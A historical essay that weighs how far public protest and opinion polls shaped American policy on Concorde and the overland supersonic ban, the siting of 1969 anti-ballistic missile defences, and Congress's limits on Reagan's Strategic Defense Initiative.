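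British Airways and Air France sued. The judges accepted that an airport owner could set noise limits, but the limits had to be reasonable and apply fairly to every aircraft. The Port Authority had spent well over a year studying Concorde's noise without setting a limit for it, and Concorde could meet the limit that already applied to other jets. The federal appeals court ruled for the airlines in September 1977, the Supreme Court declined to intervene in October, and Concorde began regular service to New York on 22 November.

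The residents delayed Concorde on its most valuable route by about 20 months, and then lost. They had persuaded the local body that controlled the runway, but the Ford and Carter administrations both supported the trial and had to consider relations with Britain and France. The New Zealand newspaper The Press had said in its 1971 editorial *Supersonic flight* that Americans were unlikely to let a foreign supersonic airliner land at any of their airports. That prediction was wrong, though not by much. Carol Berman, who led the coalition, won a seat in the New York State Senate the year after the residents lost, so the issue mattered to some voters.

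Concorde's opponents in New York probably did not cause its commercial failure, because the airlines had given up their options three years before the Port Authority acted. But uncertainty about New York made an already weak project look worse, and Sakade lists the difficulty of obtaining American landing rights among the reasons the 1974 Labour government wanted to cancel Concorde.

### Forecasts of loss and what happened

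Manufacturers completed 20 Concordes, including prototypes and test aircraft. Fourteen flew for airlines, seven each with British Airways and Air France, which were both state-owned. No other airline bought one. Supporters of the American plane had expected a very different outcome if the United States let its rivals go first.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1962: at least 150 to 170 Concordes sold (British ministry) | 14 entered airline service |
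| 1962: more than 50,000 American jobs lost if Concorde succeeded (Najeeb Halaby of the FAA) | Concorde did not succeed, and jobs fell for other reasons |
| About 1967: $40 billion in sales for an American supersonic plane (aircraft industry) | No country found a market on that scale |
| Around 1970: European success could cut the American share of the airliner market by 15 percentage points (government officials) | Concorde took almost none of the market |
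| 1971: loss of American leadership in building airliners within ten years (Senator Barry Goldwater) | American companies still built most of the world's airliners in 1981 |

Many aerospace workers lost their jobs around the time of the cancellation. *The Space Shuttle Decision* reports that the industry's production workforce fell from nearly 800,000 to just over 400,000. But the industry was already close to its low point in mid-1971, a few months after the votes, so ending a project that had not yet built a prototype cannot explain much of the fall. Spending on NASA and the military had dropped, and airlines had stopped ordering ordinary jets.

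Goldwater was right in one respect, although he was about twenty years early. In 2003, the year Concorde retired, the European company Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time, but it did so with subsonic planes. Boeing's great success of the period was the 747, which it had started as a stopgap until supersonic planes took over.

These outcomes do not fully refute the forecasts, most of which described what would happen if Concorde succeeded. American decisions contributed to its failure by closing overland routes and leaving airlines unsure where they could land. This gives some support to the argument that Congress avoided the predicted losses only because regulators then damaged Concorde's market, but it does not vindicate the forecasts. Concorde was free to fly over the oceans from the start, and even on those routes it carried too few people and burned too much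 fuel for any private airline to want it. Even the Pentagon's low forecast for an American plane on restricted routes now looks optimistic.

### Fifty years of the overland ban

The Nixon administration tried to revive the cancelled American plane in 1972 and 1973, but this produced only a modest NASA programme of supersonic research, which lasted into the early 1980s and built no airliner. In the 1990s the government and Boeing worked on a new design, the High Speed Civil Transport, but Boeing gave up because ticket prices could not cover the cost. "You and I couldn't afford to fly in the darn things," American Heritage quotes a spokesman as saying.

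The ban on overland supersonic flight lasted far longer than the campaign that produced it, partly because a regulation stays in force until someone repeals it, whereas supporters of the SST had to win a new appropriation every year. For decades, hardly anyone lost money because of the ban either, since Concorde's owners flew over the sea and no manufacturer had another supersonic airliner to sell. According to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026), the FAA has granted only four exemptions. The ban's survival is therefore weak evidence that the public still cared, because it could have lasted just as long if everyone had forgotten it.

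That changed once companies had aircraft to test. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to take the lead on rules for supersonic planes. In February 2025 Boom Supersonic showed that its test aircraft could break the sound barrier without a boom reaching the ground, using a technique known as Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so if a plane flies high and only a little faster than sound, its shock waves bend upwards before they arrive. Four months later President Trump signed an order, "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight", directing the FAA to repeal the ban.

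The FAA's proposal, published in the summer of 2026, would let operators fly supersonically over land if the pressure of the boom at the surface stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. That is about a twelfth of the average boom in the Oklahoma City tests, and neither Boeing's plane nor Concorde at its usual speed could have met the limit. The proposal would remove the ban but keep most of the protection that the public had demanded. The FAA says it will write separate rules on take-off and landing noise, which the New York residents had complained about.

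The politics are very different from those of 1971. AIN (2026) reports that the House passed a bill to lift the ban by voice vote in March 2026, in a batch of 14 transport bills. A voice vote leaves no record of how each member voted, whereas in 1971 a new rule that recorded names helped to defeat the plane. A Senate committee approved the bill in July. Its sponsor, Sen. Ted Budd, says in *Budd’s Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act Clears Committee and Heads to Senate Floor* that the country must lift the ban to keep its global leadership in technology. The race argument has returned, although no other country has a supersonic airliner in service.

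Before writing the proposal, the FAA held eight listening sessions with manufacturers and trade associations. The public had 45 days to comment. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, and the Sierra Club asked the agency to keep the ban, citing the climate as well as noise. *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric* (de Vries, 2026) reports that acousticians also objected, saying that pressure does not measure how loud or annoying a boom is. This opposition is much smaller than Shurcliff's League or the 1970 coalition.

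The 1973 rule stays in force until the FAA issues a final replacement, and Trump's order sets a deadline of June 2027 for the noise standards. Public anger may matter more later. NASA plans to fly an experimental plane, the X-59, over American communities to learn how people react to a much softer boom, and the FAA could use the results to allow noise that its current proposal would forbid. Congress and the FAA have so far relaxed the restriction only in ways that people on the ground would not hear, so they have not had to find out whether voters would still object.

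## Did protest change American missile defence in the 1960s?

Many people opposed the SST because it would fly over their homes. The Army met a similar objection in 1969, two years before Congress cancelled the SST, when it tried to put nuclear-armed anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) in the suburbs. ABMs were meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. That year the government moved most of the planned sites away from cities, and the Senate came within one vote of stopping the programme. Polls in 1969 found more Americans in favour of ABMs than against them, so majority opinion cannot explain either event. Organised opposition probably explains the move, and it contributed to the close Senate vote.

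### Missiles near cities

The Army asked for an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system from 1960, and McNamara, as defence secretary, kept refusing. He thought the technology was not ready, that civil defence and better offensive weapons would save more lives for the money, and that a missile shield would speed up the arms race. President Johnson overruled him in 1967. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, gives several reasons. China had just tested its first hydrogen bomb, the Soviet premier had refused to discuss limits on defences, and Johnson feared that Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap" in the 1968 election. The expected reaction of voters therefore helped start the programme. McNamara announced a limited system, soon called Sentinel, designed to stop the few missiles that China might have in the 1970s.

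Sentinel had two kinds of interceptor. The Spartan would fly hundreds of miles and explode a warhead of several megatons above the atmosphere. The Sprint, a small and very fast missile with a warhead of a few kilotons, would intercept enemy warheads as they fell through the air, which strips away light decoys. A Sprint could protect an area no more than about 30 miles across, so it had to stand close to what it defended. Spartans did not need to be near cities, but the planners put most Spartan sites there anyway, partly in case China built more missiles and partly so that they could add Sprints later. The 17 locations included Boston, Chicago, Detroit, Seattle, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Sentinel-Safeguard* (1973).

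In the second half of 1968 the Army told Congress that it was acquiring land for missile defence sites near Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Its engineers drilled test holes at five places around Chicago, including the village of Westchester. *Sentinel in the Backyard* (Selk, 1969) reports that a physicist from the nearby Argonne National Laboratory noticed and alerted the newspapers. People in Detroit, Seattle and Los Angeles protested too. The Federation of American Scientists warned that the sites would be "megaton magnets", drawing enemy fire onto nearby cities, and residents worried that a warhead might explode by accident.

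The best-documented protest took place in Reading, a suburb of Boston, on 29 January 1969. The Army had called a meeting to discuss roads, schools and water pipes. Its officials had found no organised opposition in the town the previous September, and a review of letters to Congress that January found none either. But opponents from across the region had arranged to fill the hall. According to an Army account (Lang 2015, *SMDC History*), 1,800 people came through a heavy snowstorm, many from outside the town and even the state. They shouted down the officers and asked about accidental explosions.

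George Rathjens, who had worked on missile defence for the Pentagon, attended the meeting. Afterwards he and two former advisers to President Kennedy, Jerome Wiesner and Richard Goodwin, urged Senator Edward Kennedy to join the opposition. The senator wrote to Melvin Laird, the new defence secretary. On 6 February, eight days after the meeting, the Pentagon stopped all construction and land purchases for Sentinel.

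### Why the sites moved

Nixon had ordered a review of strategic weapons on 20 January, before the Reading meeting, so some change might have come without that meeting. The Pentagon told reporters that it had stopped work because of a budget review, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Defence by A.B.M*. But Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that Laird had called the halt "in order to pull the teeth of public criticism". The Army's historians also attribute the halt to opposition, along with "certain changes in the threat".

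On 14 March Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard. It would have up to 12 sites, and the first two would protect Minuteman missiles, which were land-based nuclear missiles, in Montana and North Dakota. Nixon said in *Press Conference No. 4* that no system could adequately defend the cities, and that the best way to save lives was to protect the weapons that deterred an attack.

There was a respectable military case for defending missile fields instead of cities. The Soviet Union was building missiles faster than the Pentagon had expected, and a missile field is easier to defend than a city. The defenders can ignore any warhead that will miss the silos, and they can lose most of the silos as long as enough survive to strike back. But Sentinel had already included four sites in Minuteman fields. In *Modified Sentinel System*, Kissinger (1969) told Nixon that the new plan made "no real change"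 to the defence of Minuteman, and that moving the other sites up to 50 miles from the cities would not in itself change what the system could do.

The new plan protected bomber bases better, mainly because its radars could also look for missiles launched from submarines to the south, and this partly explains the relocation. Cost explains very little of it, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SENTINEL Program Review* (1969) put the investment at $5.8 billion for the revised system and $6 billion for Sentinel. If the Vietnam War and tight budgets had been the main cause, Nixon would probably have bought less missile defence, but he proposed buying nearly the same amount for different sites.

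Officials also wrote down the political motive at the time. The deputy defence secretary, Packard (1969), sent the White House *Amendments to FY 1970 Defense Budget*, a paper comparing four options. Along with several strategic advantages of the revised system, it listed the absence of interceptors in major cities, "thereby reducing domestic criticism". Kissinger expected critics to see the relocation merely as an attempt to reduce that criticism. However, the minutes of the meeting on the plan (National Security Council, 1969) record discussion of the Soviet and Chinese threats, the budget and Congress, but not of the protests.

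Protest seems to have been the main reason the sites left the suburbs, and one of several reasons Nixon changed the system's purpose. It constrained the programme by redirecting it. Moving the sites also made it much harder to expand Sentinel into a "thick" shield against a Soviet attack, as some of the Joint Chiefs had hoped to do. According to Kissinger, radars more than about 50 miles from a city could not control the Sprint missiles around it, so an expansion would have required a new set of radars.

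### What the majority thought

*Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense* (Graham, 1986) collects the questions and results of 74 national polls on missile defence. The table gives the main ones from the years of the dispute.

| Date | Subject of the question | For | Against | Neutral or no view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1968 | Building up anti-missile defences | 60% | 23% | 17% |
| April 1969 | Nixon's decision, described to everyone (Harris) | 48% | 25% | 27% |
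| April 1969 | Nixon's plan, asked only of people who had a view (Gallup) | 23% | 18% | 59% |
| May 1969 | The same Gallup question | 25% | 14% | 61% |
| July 1969 | The same Gallup question | 18% | 10% | 72% |
| January 1971 | Federal spending on ABMs | 15% increase | 40% cut | 45% |
| March 1972 | Protecting most big cities and important bases with ABMs | 73% | 14% | 14% |

The two polls from April 1969 differ mostly because of how the pollsters asked. Harris described the plan, including its $7 billion price, and then asked everyone for an opinion. Gallup first asked whether people had heard of the programme and had a view on it, and only about four in ten said yes to both. By July, after months of argument in Congress, fewer than three in ten did. Many of the others may have seen no need for a new system. In June 1968, 70% of Americans polled said the United States already had some ABMs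 ready for use, when it had none.

The argument that the US should keep up with the Russians was popular. In April 1969, 60% of survey respondents agreed that the Russians had installed 66 ABMs, "so we should have some, too". But 49% also agreed that the government could have spent the $7 billion better on education, health, housing and poverty. Both figures are probably too high because people tend to agree with statements put to them in surveys (acquiescence bias).

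Americans were a little less keen on missiles near their own homes. In 1964, 61% gave the highest rating to placing ABMs around all large cities, and 46% gave it to placing them around the city nearest to them. The share who would rather live somewhere without ABMs rose from 13% in 1964 to 23% in 1968, before the main protests, but about twice as many still preferred a protected area. The crowd in Reading therefore did not speak for most Americans, and perhaps not for most people in cities. The protesters felt strongly enough to go out in a snowstorm, while most supporters had only told a pollster they were in favour.

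Graham found that people with more than a college education were the first to shift from supporting anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to opposing them. The shift began in April 1969 and continued in July. He thinks scientists had persuaded them the system would not work. He dates the wider public's shift to January 1971, when 40% wanted to cut spending on ABMs and 15% wanted to increase it.

The later date, 1971, is doubtful. Another 32% wanted no change in spending, so more people wanted to keep or raise it than to cut it. The earlier polls had not asked about spending in the same way, so the apparent turn may be due to the change in question wording. In March 1972, when pollsters asked about protection without mentioning money, most people were still in favour. Even if the public did turn in 1971, that was too late to have caused the relocation or the close Senate vote.

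### Scientists and the Senate

Four days before Nixon announced Safeguard, his adviser Bryce Harlow told him that Johnson's system had no chance in the Senate and that a modified version would lose by 58 to 42. Nixon lobbied hard. His aide Patrick Buchanan proposed releasing secret information about Soviet and Chinese forces at the crucial moment, and admitted it would "scare the American people some perhaps". Alexander Haig, Kissinger's military assistant, thought such tactics would alienate "sophisticated Americans".

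Many scientists already opposed the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. Congress had usually heard about weapons from government experts, but on 6 March 1969 outside scientists began to testify, most prominently against the system. Every former presidential science adviser opposed it. Kissinger responded with a memo that he titled "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM", which covered scientists who "probably favor the ABM".

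On 6 August the Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favour. A few weeks earlier, Gallup had found 18% in favour and 10% opposed. Opposition was much stronger in the Senate than among the public, and senators who voted no were not following a national majority.

Expert dissent is another possible explanation, but it had failed before. In October 1965 a panel of the president's science advisers recommended against deploying a similar system. Burr (2000), in *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*, writes that McNamara accepted the panel's basic arguments, but that its influence was fading by 1967 as political pressure for an anti-ballistic missile system grew. Scientists made much the same arguments in 1969, but by then the siting disputes had given them an audience. Scientists had helped to create those disputes, first in Westchester and then in Reading,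 so it is hard to separate the effect of expert dissent from that of organised opposition.

Vietnam probably helped the ABM's opponents too. Army historians place the debate amid inflation, cost overruns and arguments about social needs, and Graham finds that the public had turned against higher military spending by July 1969. He considers it unusual that polls still showed more people for the ABM than against it while support for the rest of the military budget fell. The war may have made senators more sceptical of the Pentagon, but it did not turn the public against the ABM.

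Doubts inside the government had less influence on the vote, because officials mostly kept them private and Nixon ignored them. Lee DuBridge, his science adviser, told him in March 1969 that Safeguard "can't really do the job". An Army analysis reported to the White House in January 1970 estimated that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles in an all-out attack. Each site depended on a single large radar inherited from Sentinel, and destroying it would disable the whole site. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, said Safeguard would meet its specifications but contribute very little to its military missions. These doubts mattered later, when the programme had few supporters left.

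### Bargaining with Moscow

Nixon claimed in his memoirs that he had wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip, and Wiesner recalled hearing the same from him soon after the announcement. If that was his whole plan from the start, the 1972 treaty was a success for Nixon and offers little evidence about the effect of public pressure. Spinardi doubts that it was. Nixon kept asking for a defence of the population against China, the part Congress liked least and a poor choice if he meant only to trade it away. In May 1969 Kissinger advised him that a complete ban on ABMs was probably not in the American interest.

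When arms talks began in November 1969, the administration's position at home was already weakening. Congress would pay for a few sites at missile fields but not for the nationwide system. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed that each side defend only its capital. The Soviets promptly accepted because Moscow already had an ABM system, but the Senate refused to support one for Washington. White House staff feared protests from residents who did not want the missiles, and from people elsewhere who objected to defending "politicians and generals but not ordinary people". Kissinger complained in January 1971 that the government was building "an area defense which we can't have" and negotiating for a defence of Washington that it did not want.

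Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country two sites, one for its capital and one for a missile field, and banned ABMs based in space, which later hindered Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* describes these limits as far from what Nixon and Kissinger had first intended. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat at the talks, thought the 1969 debate had shown Nixon that political support for the ABM would not last, which made him more willing to trade it.

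Soviet leaders also wanted limits, though they had no Senate to satisfy. Their chief negotiator argued in 1969 that an ABM race threatened the security of both sides. Each side could defeat the other's defence by building more missiles, so both had reason to stop, whatever their citizens thought. American opposition to ABM made an agreement more likely and its limits tighter, but it could not have produced a treaty if Moscow had wanted to keep racing.

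Nixon could have cited polls to justify either building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system or giving it up. The share of Americans in favour of an agreement to limit ABMs rose from 69% in September 1970 to 74% in February 1972, and 79% approved of the treaty that June. But in March 1972 most also wanted ABMs around the big cities.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union cut the treaty allowance to one missile defence site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept its Safeguard site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which the Army declared fully operational in the autumn of 1975. Within days the House voted to shut it down, and the Senate agreed in November. Burr calls this the first time that Congress had ended a nuclear weapons programme on its own. Safeguard had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 prices, the Pentagon had confirmed that a Soviet attack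 could overwhelm it, and the treaty had ruled out any expansion.

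## Did public opinion limit the Strategic Defense Initiative?

The ABM Treaty of 1972 forbade a nationwide missile shield, and in March 1983 President Reagan proposed one. Congress paid for research on his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) but always gave him less than he asked for, and in 1987 it limited tests to those allowed under a strict reading of the treaty. Most Americans liked the idea of a shield, so majority opposition cannot explain those limits. The public probably had more influence before SDI existed, when a mass movement against nuclear weapons alarmed the White House.

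### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Activists in western Massachusetts put the idea on the ballot that November in three state senate districts. It passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Reagan.

Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, traces the nuclear freeze campaign through White House files. He thinks the administration did much to build the movement by starting a large arms programme while some officials talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze, more than at any earlier American protest. In November nine states held referendums on a freeze, and all but Arizona voted in favour. Reagan's home state of California approved it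 by 52% to 48%.

In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding nuclear freeze resolution that left the American and Soviet governments to decide when and how to freeze. Soon afterwards Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, and in November the Senate rejected the resolution.

Members of Congress could vote for both the freeze and the MX because support for the freeze was wide but not very strong. A *Newsweek* poll in March 1982 found 60% in favour, although 43% had not heard of the campaign. In December a TIME poll found that 54% thought the movement was mostly people who often joined protests, and 39% agreed with Reagan's unsupported claim that foreign Communists had duped its leaders.

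### Was SDI an answer to the freeze?

White House officials saw the nuclear freeze movement as a serious electoral threat. In April 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" the administration faced. By late May a group under David Gergen and Robert McFarlane was working against the movement. James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, argued that the administration should adopt the word "freeze" to win over some of the movement's supporters. The Catholic bishops were meanwhile drafting a letter that condemned the arms race, and an anonymous memo that December warned of "deeper and deeper" losses among Catholic voters in 1984.

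Some promoters of missile defence offered it as a way to counter the nuclear freeze movement. The physicist Edward Teller wrote to Reagan in July 1982 that the technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to those who wanted a freeze. Gregory Fossedal of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, predicted in a magazine that satellites armed against missiles would turn the movement "inside out". Reagan announced SDI while the House was debating the freeze. Maar concludes that the administration used SDI to take over the movement's moral argument, and the State Department's historians also list the wish to silence critics among the administration's motives.

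This evidence is weaker than it looks. Neither Teller nor Fossedal made the decision, and both were promoting something they already wanted. The 1982 memos that Maar quotes contain proposals for speeches, newspaper articles and friendlier language, but none for a shield. Reagan also had his own reasons for wanting a shield. His adviser Martin Anderson dated Reagan's interest to a 1979 visit to the command centre for North American air defence, where officers told him they could not stop even one incoming missile. Biographers such as Paul Lettow stress Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons.

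The MX missile gave officials another reason to turn to defence. Congress refused to pay for its production in December 1982, when a TIME poll found 35% of the public in favour of the missile and 51% against. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had failed to find a way of basing it that Congress would accept, and in February 1983 they advised Reagan to look harder at missile defence. If public opinion helped create SDI, it may have done so as much by making it hard to win support for a new offensive missile as through the mass protest in Central Park.

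The freeze movement probably affected when and how Reagan presented the missile shield more than whether he wanted one. In his March 1983 speech, he promised to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which sounded more like the protesters than like his own officials two years earlier.

Maar also argues that SDI broke the freeze movement, but the House passed the freeze resolution six weeks after Reagan's speech. In a May 1983 Gallup poll, 63% of people wanted a freeze and 23% did not, even after being told that it would stop both countries from developing defences against nuclear weapons. The movement faded over the following year for other reasons as well. The Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, and Walter Mondale, the 1984 Democratic presidential candidate, did little with the issue.

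### What the polls found

Graham collected 46 national surveys about missile defence in space, taken between May 1981 and November 1985. Support varied widely with the question. In April 1984 Penn & Schoen asked about "defensive weapons that would operate in space in order to protect the US", and 75% were in favour. In March 1985 Harris asked about "spending billions of dollars" on a system of laser and particle beams, and 39% were in favour.

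Different firms took those two polls, eleven months apart. Harris had also just read its respondents several statements, including one that the cost could reach $50 billion for a system that "might not even work". The wording of the question therefore explains only part of the gap. A September 1984 survey by Abt gives a cleaner test, because the same people answered the question with and without conditions.

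| Date | What the question asked about | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1984 | Weapons in space to destroy incoming missiles (Penn & Schoen) | 75% | 17% |
| September 1984 | A defence against nuclear missiles and bombers (Abt) | 80% | 16% |
| September 1984 | The same, if it raised defence spending by at least 10% | 58% | 35% |
| September 1984 | The same, if it used nuclear explosives and let 10% through | 44% | 48% |
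| January 1985 | Whether the system would be worth its cost (CBS/New York Times) | 40% | 46% |
| March 1985 | Spending billions on beam weapons in space (Harris) | 39% | 56% |
| November 1985 | Developing SDI, all things considered (Los Angeles Times) | 58% | 30% |

In the Abt survey, the cost reduced support by 22 points, but a majority remained in favour. Abt also found that 57% supported a leaky defence without nuclear explosives, but only 44% supported an equally leaky one with them. Most SDI designs did not use nuclear explosives, though Teller promoted a laser powered by a nuclear explosion in orbit. Some pollsters nevertheless described the whole programme as a "nuclear system in space". When CBS and the New York Times asked whether people would feel secure with such a system or worry about nuclear weapons in space, 60% said they would worry.

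Many people wanted the shield but thought it cost too much. In the Los Angeles Times poll of November 1985, 58% said that the country should develop SDI, and 59% said that $26 billion for five years of research was too much. If everyone in the sample answered both questions, at least 17% of them must have held both views.

Most Americans also wanted to negotiate limits on such weapons. In July 1984, 82% favoured talks with the Soviet Union on outlawing weapons in space. In October 1985, 74% told ABC and the Washington Post that a large cut in nuclear arms was more important than space weapons, and 20% said the opposite. But when the same pollsters asked in November whether the United States should give up the weapons if this were the only way to get a cut, 52% said no and 41% said yes. Many respondents saw no need to choose between space weapons and arms cuts. In January 1985, 47% told Gallup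 that developing SDI would make an arms agreement more likely, and 32% said less likely.

The race argument worked for SDI as it had for the ABM. In a July 1985 poll, 64% said they would be more likely to support the American programme if the Soviet Union were doing advanced research of the same kind. Only 17% had heard even a fair amount about any Soviet programme.

Two series of polls from this period kept their wording unchanged. Roper asked three times whether the United States should build a defence in space, and the share saying yes fell from 54% in July 1984 to 43% in July 1985. In ABC and Washington Post polls, approval rose from 41% in July 1985 to 48% in October and 55% in November, when Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva. This 14-point rise in four months suggests that support was not very firm.

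Graham estimated that no more than a quarter of the public followed the subject closely. In January 1985 CBS and the New York Times asked what people expected Reagan to accomplish in his second term, and 1% mentioned defence or Star Wars. Mondale had attacked the programme in a televised debate the previous October, but viewers asked about that issue found Reagan more convincing by 57% to 23%.

### Reykjavik

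Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. Gorbachev offered large cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States confined SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

Much of the press called the summit a failure, but the public sided with Reagan. In a telephone poll of 806 people for TIME's *Assessing the Summit* (1986), 64% favoured developing Star Wars and 26% opposed it, compared with 59% and 34% in November 1985. The five-point rise in support is small given the poll's four-point margin of error, but the eight-point drop in opposition is more convincing. Among people who had followed the summit, 69% said Reagan was right to reject the offer.

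Harris posed a starker choice. Reason's *Don't Trade SDI—For Anything* reports that 55% chose going ahead with Star Wars and 36% chose an agreement to eliminate all strategic missiles. A year earlier, three-quarters of Americans had ranked arms reduction above space weapons. The questions differ, and Reason, a libertarian magazine, was arguing for the programme, but both polls after Reykjavik suggest that a popular president had moved opinion by refusing to bargain.

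TIME also asked how a candidate's support for Star Wars would affect people's votes in the coming congressional elections. About 30% said it would make them more likely to vote for the candidate, 13% less likely, and 52% said it would make no difference. Judging by those figures, opposing SDI was politically riskier for a senator than voting to fund it.

### What Congress paid

The table shows the Pentagon's requests for SDI and the amounts Congress appropriated, in rounded billions of dollars. Each fiscal year begins the previous October.

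| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

Reagan had planned to spend $26 billion in the first five years, and Congress approved about $15 billion. That slowed the programme considerably, but its funding still grew every year while he was president, even as Congress cut the total defence budget in real terms.

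Congress funded research on a missile shield but granted less than the administration requested, which appears to be what the public wanted. Nobody can show that the polls caused this. If members had been following the polls closely, the cuts should have eased after the Reykjavik summit, when support for SDI rose. But when Congress settled the 1988 budget more than a year later, it granted 69% of the request, hardly more than the 67% it had granted for 1987.

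Senators explained their resistance to SDI by their own doubts about it rather than by public opinion. In June 1985 the Senate voted four times against cutting SDI below $3 billion, but its Armed Services Committee had already cut $800 million from the administration's request. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Support Seen Eroding*, Barry Goldwater, the committee's Republican chairman, said that many senators did not trust the programme. Sam Nunn of Georgia, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Reagan had promised to abolish nuclear weapons, which hardly any informed person believed possible. Nunn also suspected the administration of handing out research contracts to "buy intellectual support". Other senators feared that SDI would damage arms control.

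Nunn did consider how voters would react in the future. He predicted that once the public learned the shield could not do what Reagan said, "there's going to be disillusionment", and the programme would lose almost all its support in Congress within a year or two. This was rational anticipation, but the disillusionment did not come. Sixteen months later, support in the TIME poll was higher than before, and Congress was still funding the programme.

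The federal deficit seems to have mattered more than public opinion. A December 1985 law set declining limits on the deficit, so weapons programmes had to share a smaller total. Opponents of SDI could cut a billion dollars from it without voting against defence research, and members of Congress who liked SDI could spend the billion on ships or tanks.

The Democrats won control of the Senate in November 1986, which made Nunn chairman of the Armed Services Committee. The election therefore affected SDI, but voters cannot have intended this, since most of those TIME polled had said Star Wars would not affect their vote.

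### A treaty that few people knew

The strictest limit on SDI came from a dispute over the meaning of the ABM Treaty. The treaty banned developing and testing space-based ABM systems as well as deploying them. In an attached statement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to discuss limits on any new systems that relied on "other physical principles", such as lasers. Under the narrow reading, which both governments had followed, the ban on testing in space also covered lasers. In October 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a broad reading, under which the ban covered only the kinds of interceptor and radar that existed in 1972. After protests from Congress and American allies, it said it would keep SDI within the narrow reading for the time being, but insisted that the broad one was legally correct.

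Nunn reviewed the record of the Senate's 1972 debate on the treaty, including the parts still secret, and presented his findings in three speeches in March 1987. He argued that the Senate had approved the treaty because Nixon's officials had told it that the ban covered future systems. If a president could later change a treaty's meaning on his own, the Senate's consent to any treaty would be worth little. Nunn did not oppose missile defence, which made him hard to dismiss. He and Senator Carl Levin of Michigan added a clause to the 1988 defence bill to stop tests that went beyond the narrow reading. Senate Republicans held up the bill for about four months before the two sides agreed to limit SDI to a list of tests that the Pentagon had already planned, all of which complied with that reading.

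The public can hardly have demanded that the United States keep to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, since only 36% of Americans had heard of it in September 1985. Pollsters had to explain the treaty to the rest, and the answers depended on how they did so. When Marttila & Kiley told people that supporters thought the treaty had made the world safer, 48% wanted to keep it and 37% preferred to develop Star Wars. Four months earlier, a survey for the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for a stronger defence, had asked whether to deploy Star Wars even if the United States had to renegotiate or leave its arms agreements. In that survey, 69% said yes and 7% said no.

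Organised opponents of SDI took up the treaty. A briefing paper for SDI's supporters, now in the Reagan Library (2024), lists the members of a National Campaign to Save the ABM Treaty, including the Arms Control Association, Common Cause, the Federation of American Scientists and SANE, a long-established peace group. The Union of Concerned Scientists was running television advertisements against SDI. These groups kept attention on the issue in Washington, but they drew far smaller crowds than those of 1982. The decisive argument was about the powers of the Senate, and a senator could agree with Nunn on that and still favour a shield.

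### The physicists

Physicists organised against SDI more thoroughly than any other profession. By May 1986, 3,700 university teachers and 2,800 graduate students had signed a pledge, begun at Cornell and the University of Illinois, to refuse money from the programme. Signers were a majority in 59 physics departments. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (1986) also describes a separate letter from scientists in government and industrial laboratories. In it, they asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. The letter did not require signers to refuse funds, because these scientists rarely controlled their funding sources.

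A petition shows only how many people signed it, so the Union of Concerned Scientists paid for a survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. The respondents opposed deploying the system by 62% to 23% and testing it by 49% to 43%, but favoured basic laboratory research by 77% to 21%. Two-thirds thought SDI was unlikely to protect the whole population. By contrast, 58% of the general public thought in November 1985 that the system could work.

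William Shurcliff, who had led the campaign against the sonic boom, came out of retirement to poll the members of the National Academy of Sciences about SDI. Of the 530 who replied, 461 opposed the programme and 20 supported it. He had written in his covering letter that SDI was "doomed to failure" and that he would use the results to persuade Congress, so the ratio is a poor measure of scientific opinion.

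The boycott probably did the programme little harm. Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to its director, pointed out that very little SDI work was the kind of basic research done in universities, and the big contracts went to companies. About 90 scientists also formed a group to support the programme. The physicists' doubts about the shield had more effect, as evidence against it. Congress ended up close to the position of those surveyed, with plenty of money for research, strict limits on testing and no deployment. Members could have reached that position without the physicists, but the experts were much more likely than the public to think the shield would not work.

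### The end of the programme

In January 1991, before SDI was renamed, President Bush sharply narrowed its aim from blunting a Soviet attack to stopping a limited number of missiles from any source. That winter Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and television showed American Patriot missiles launched to intercept them. Congress raised SDI's budget to about $4 billion for 1992.

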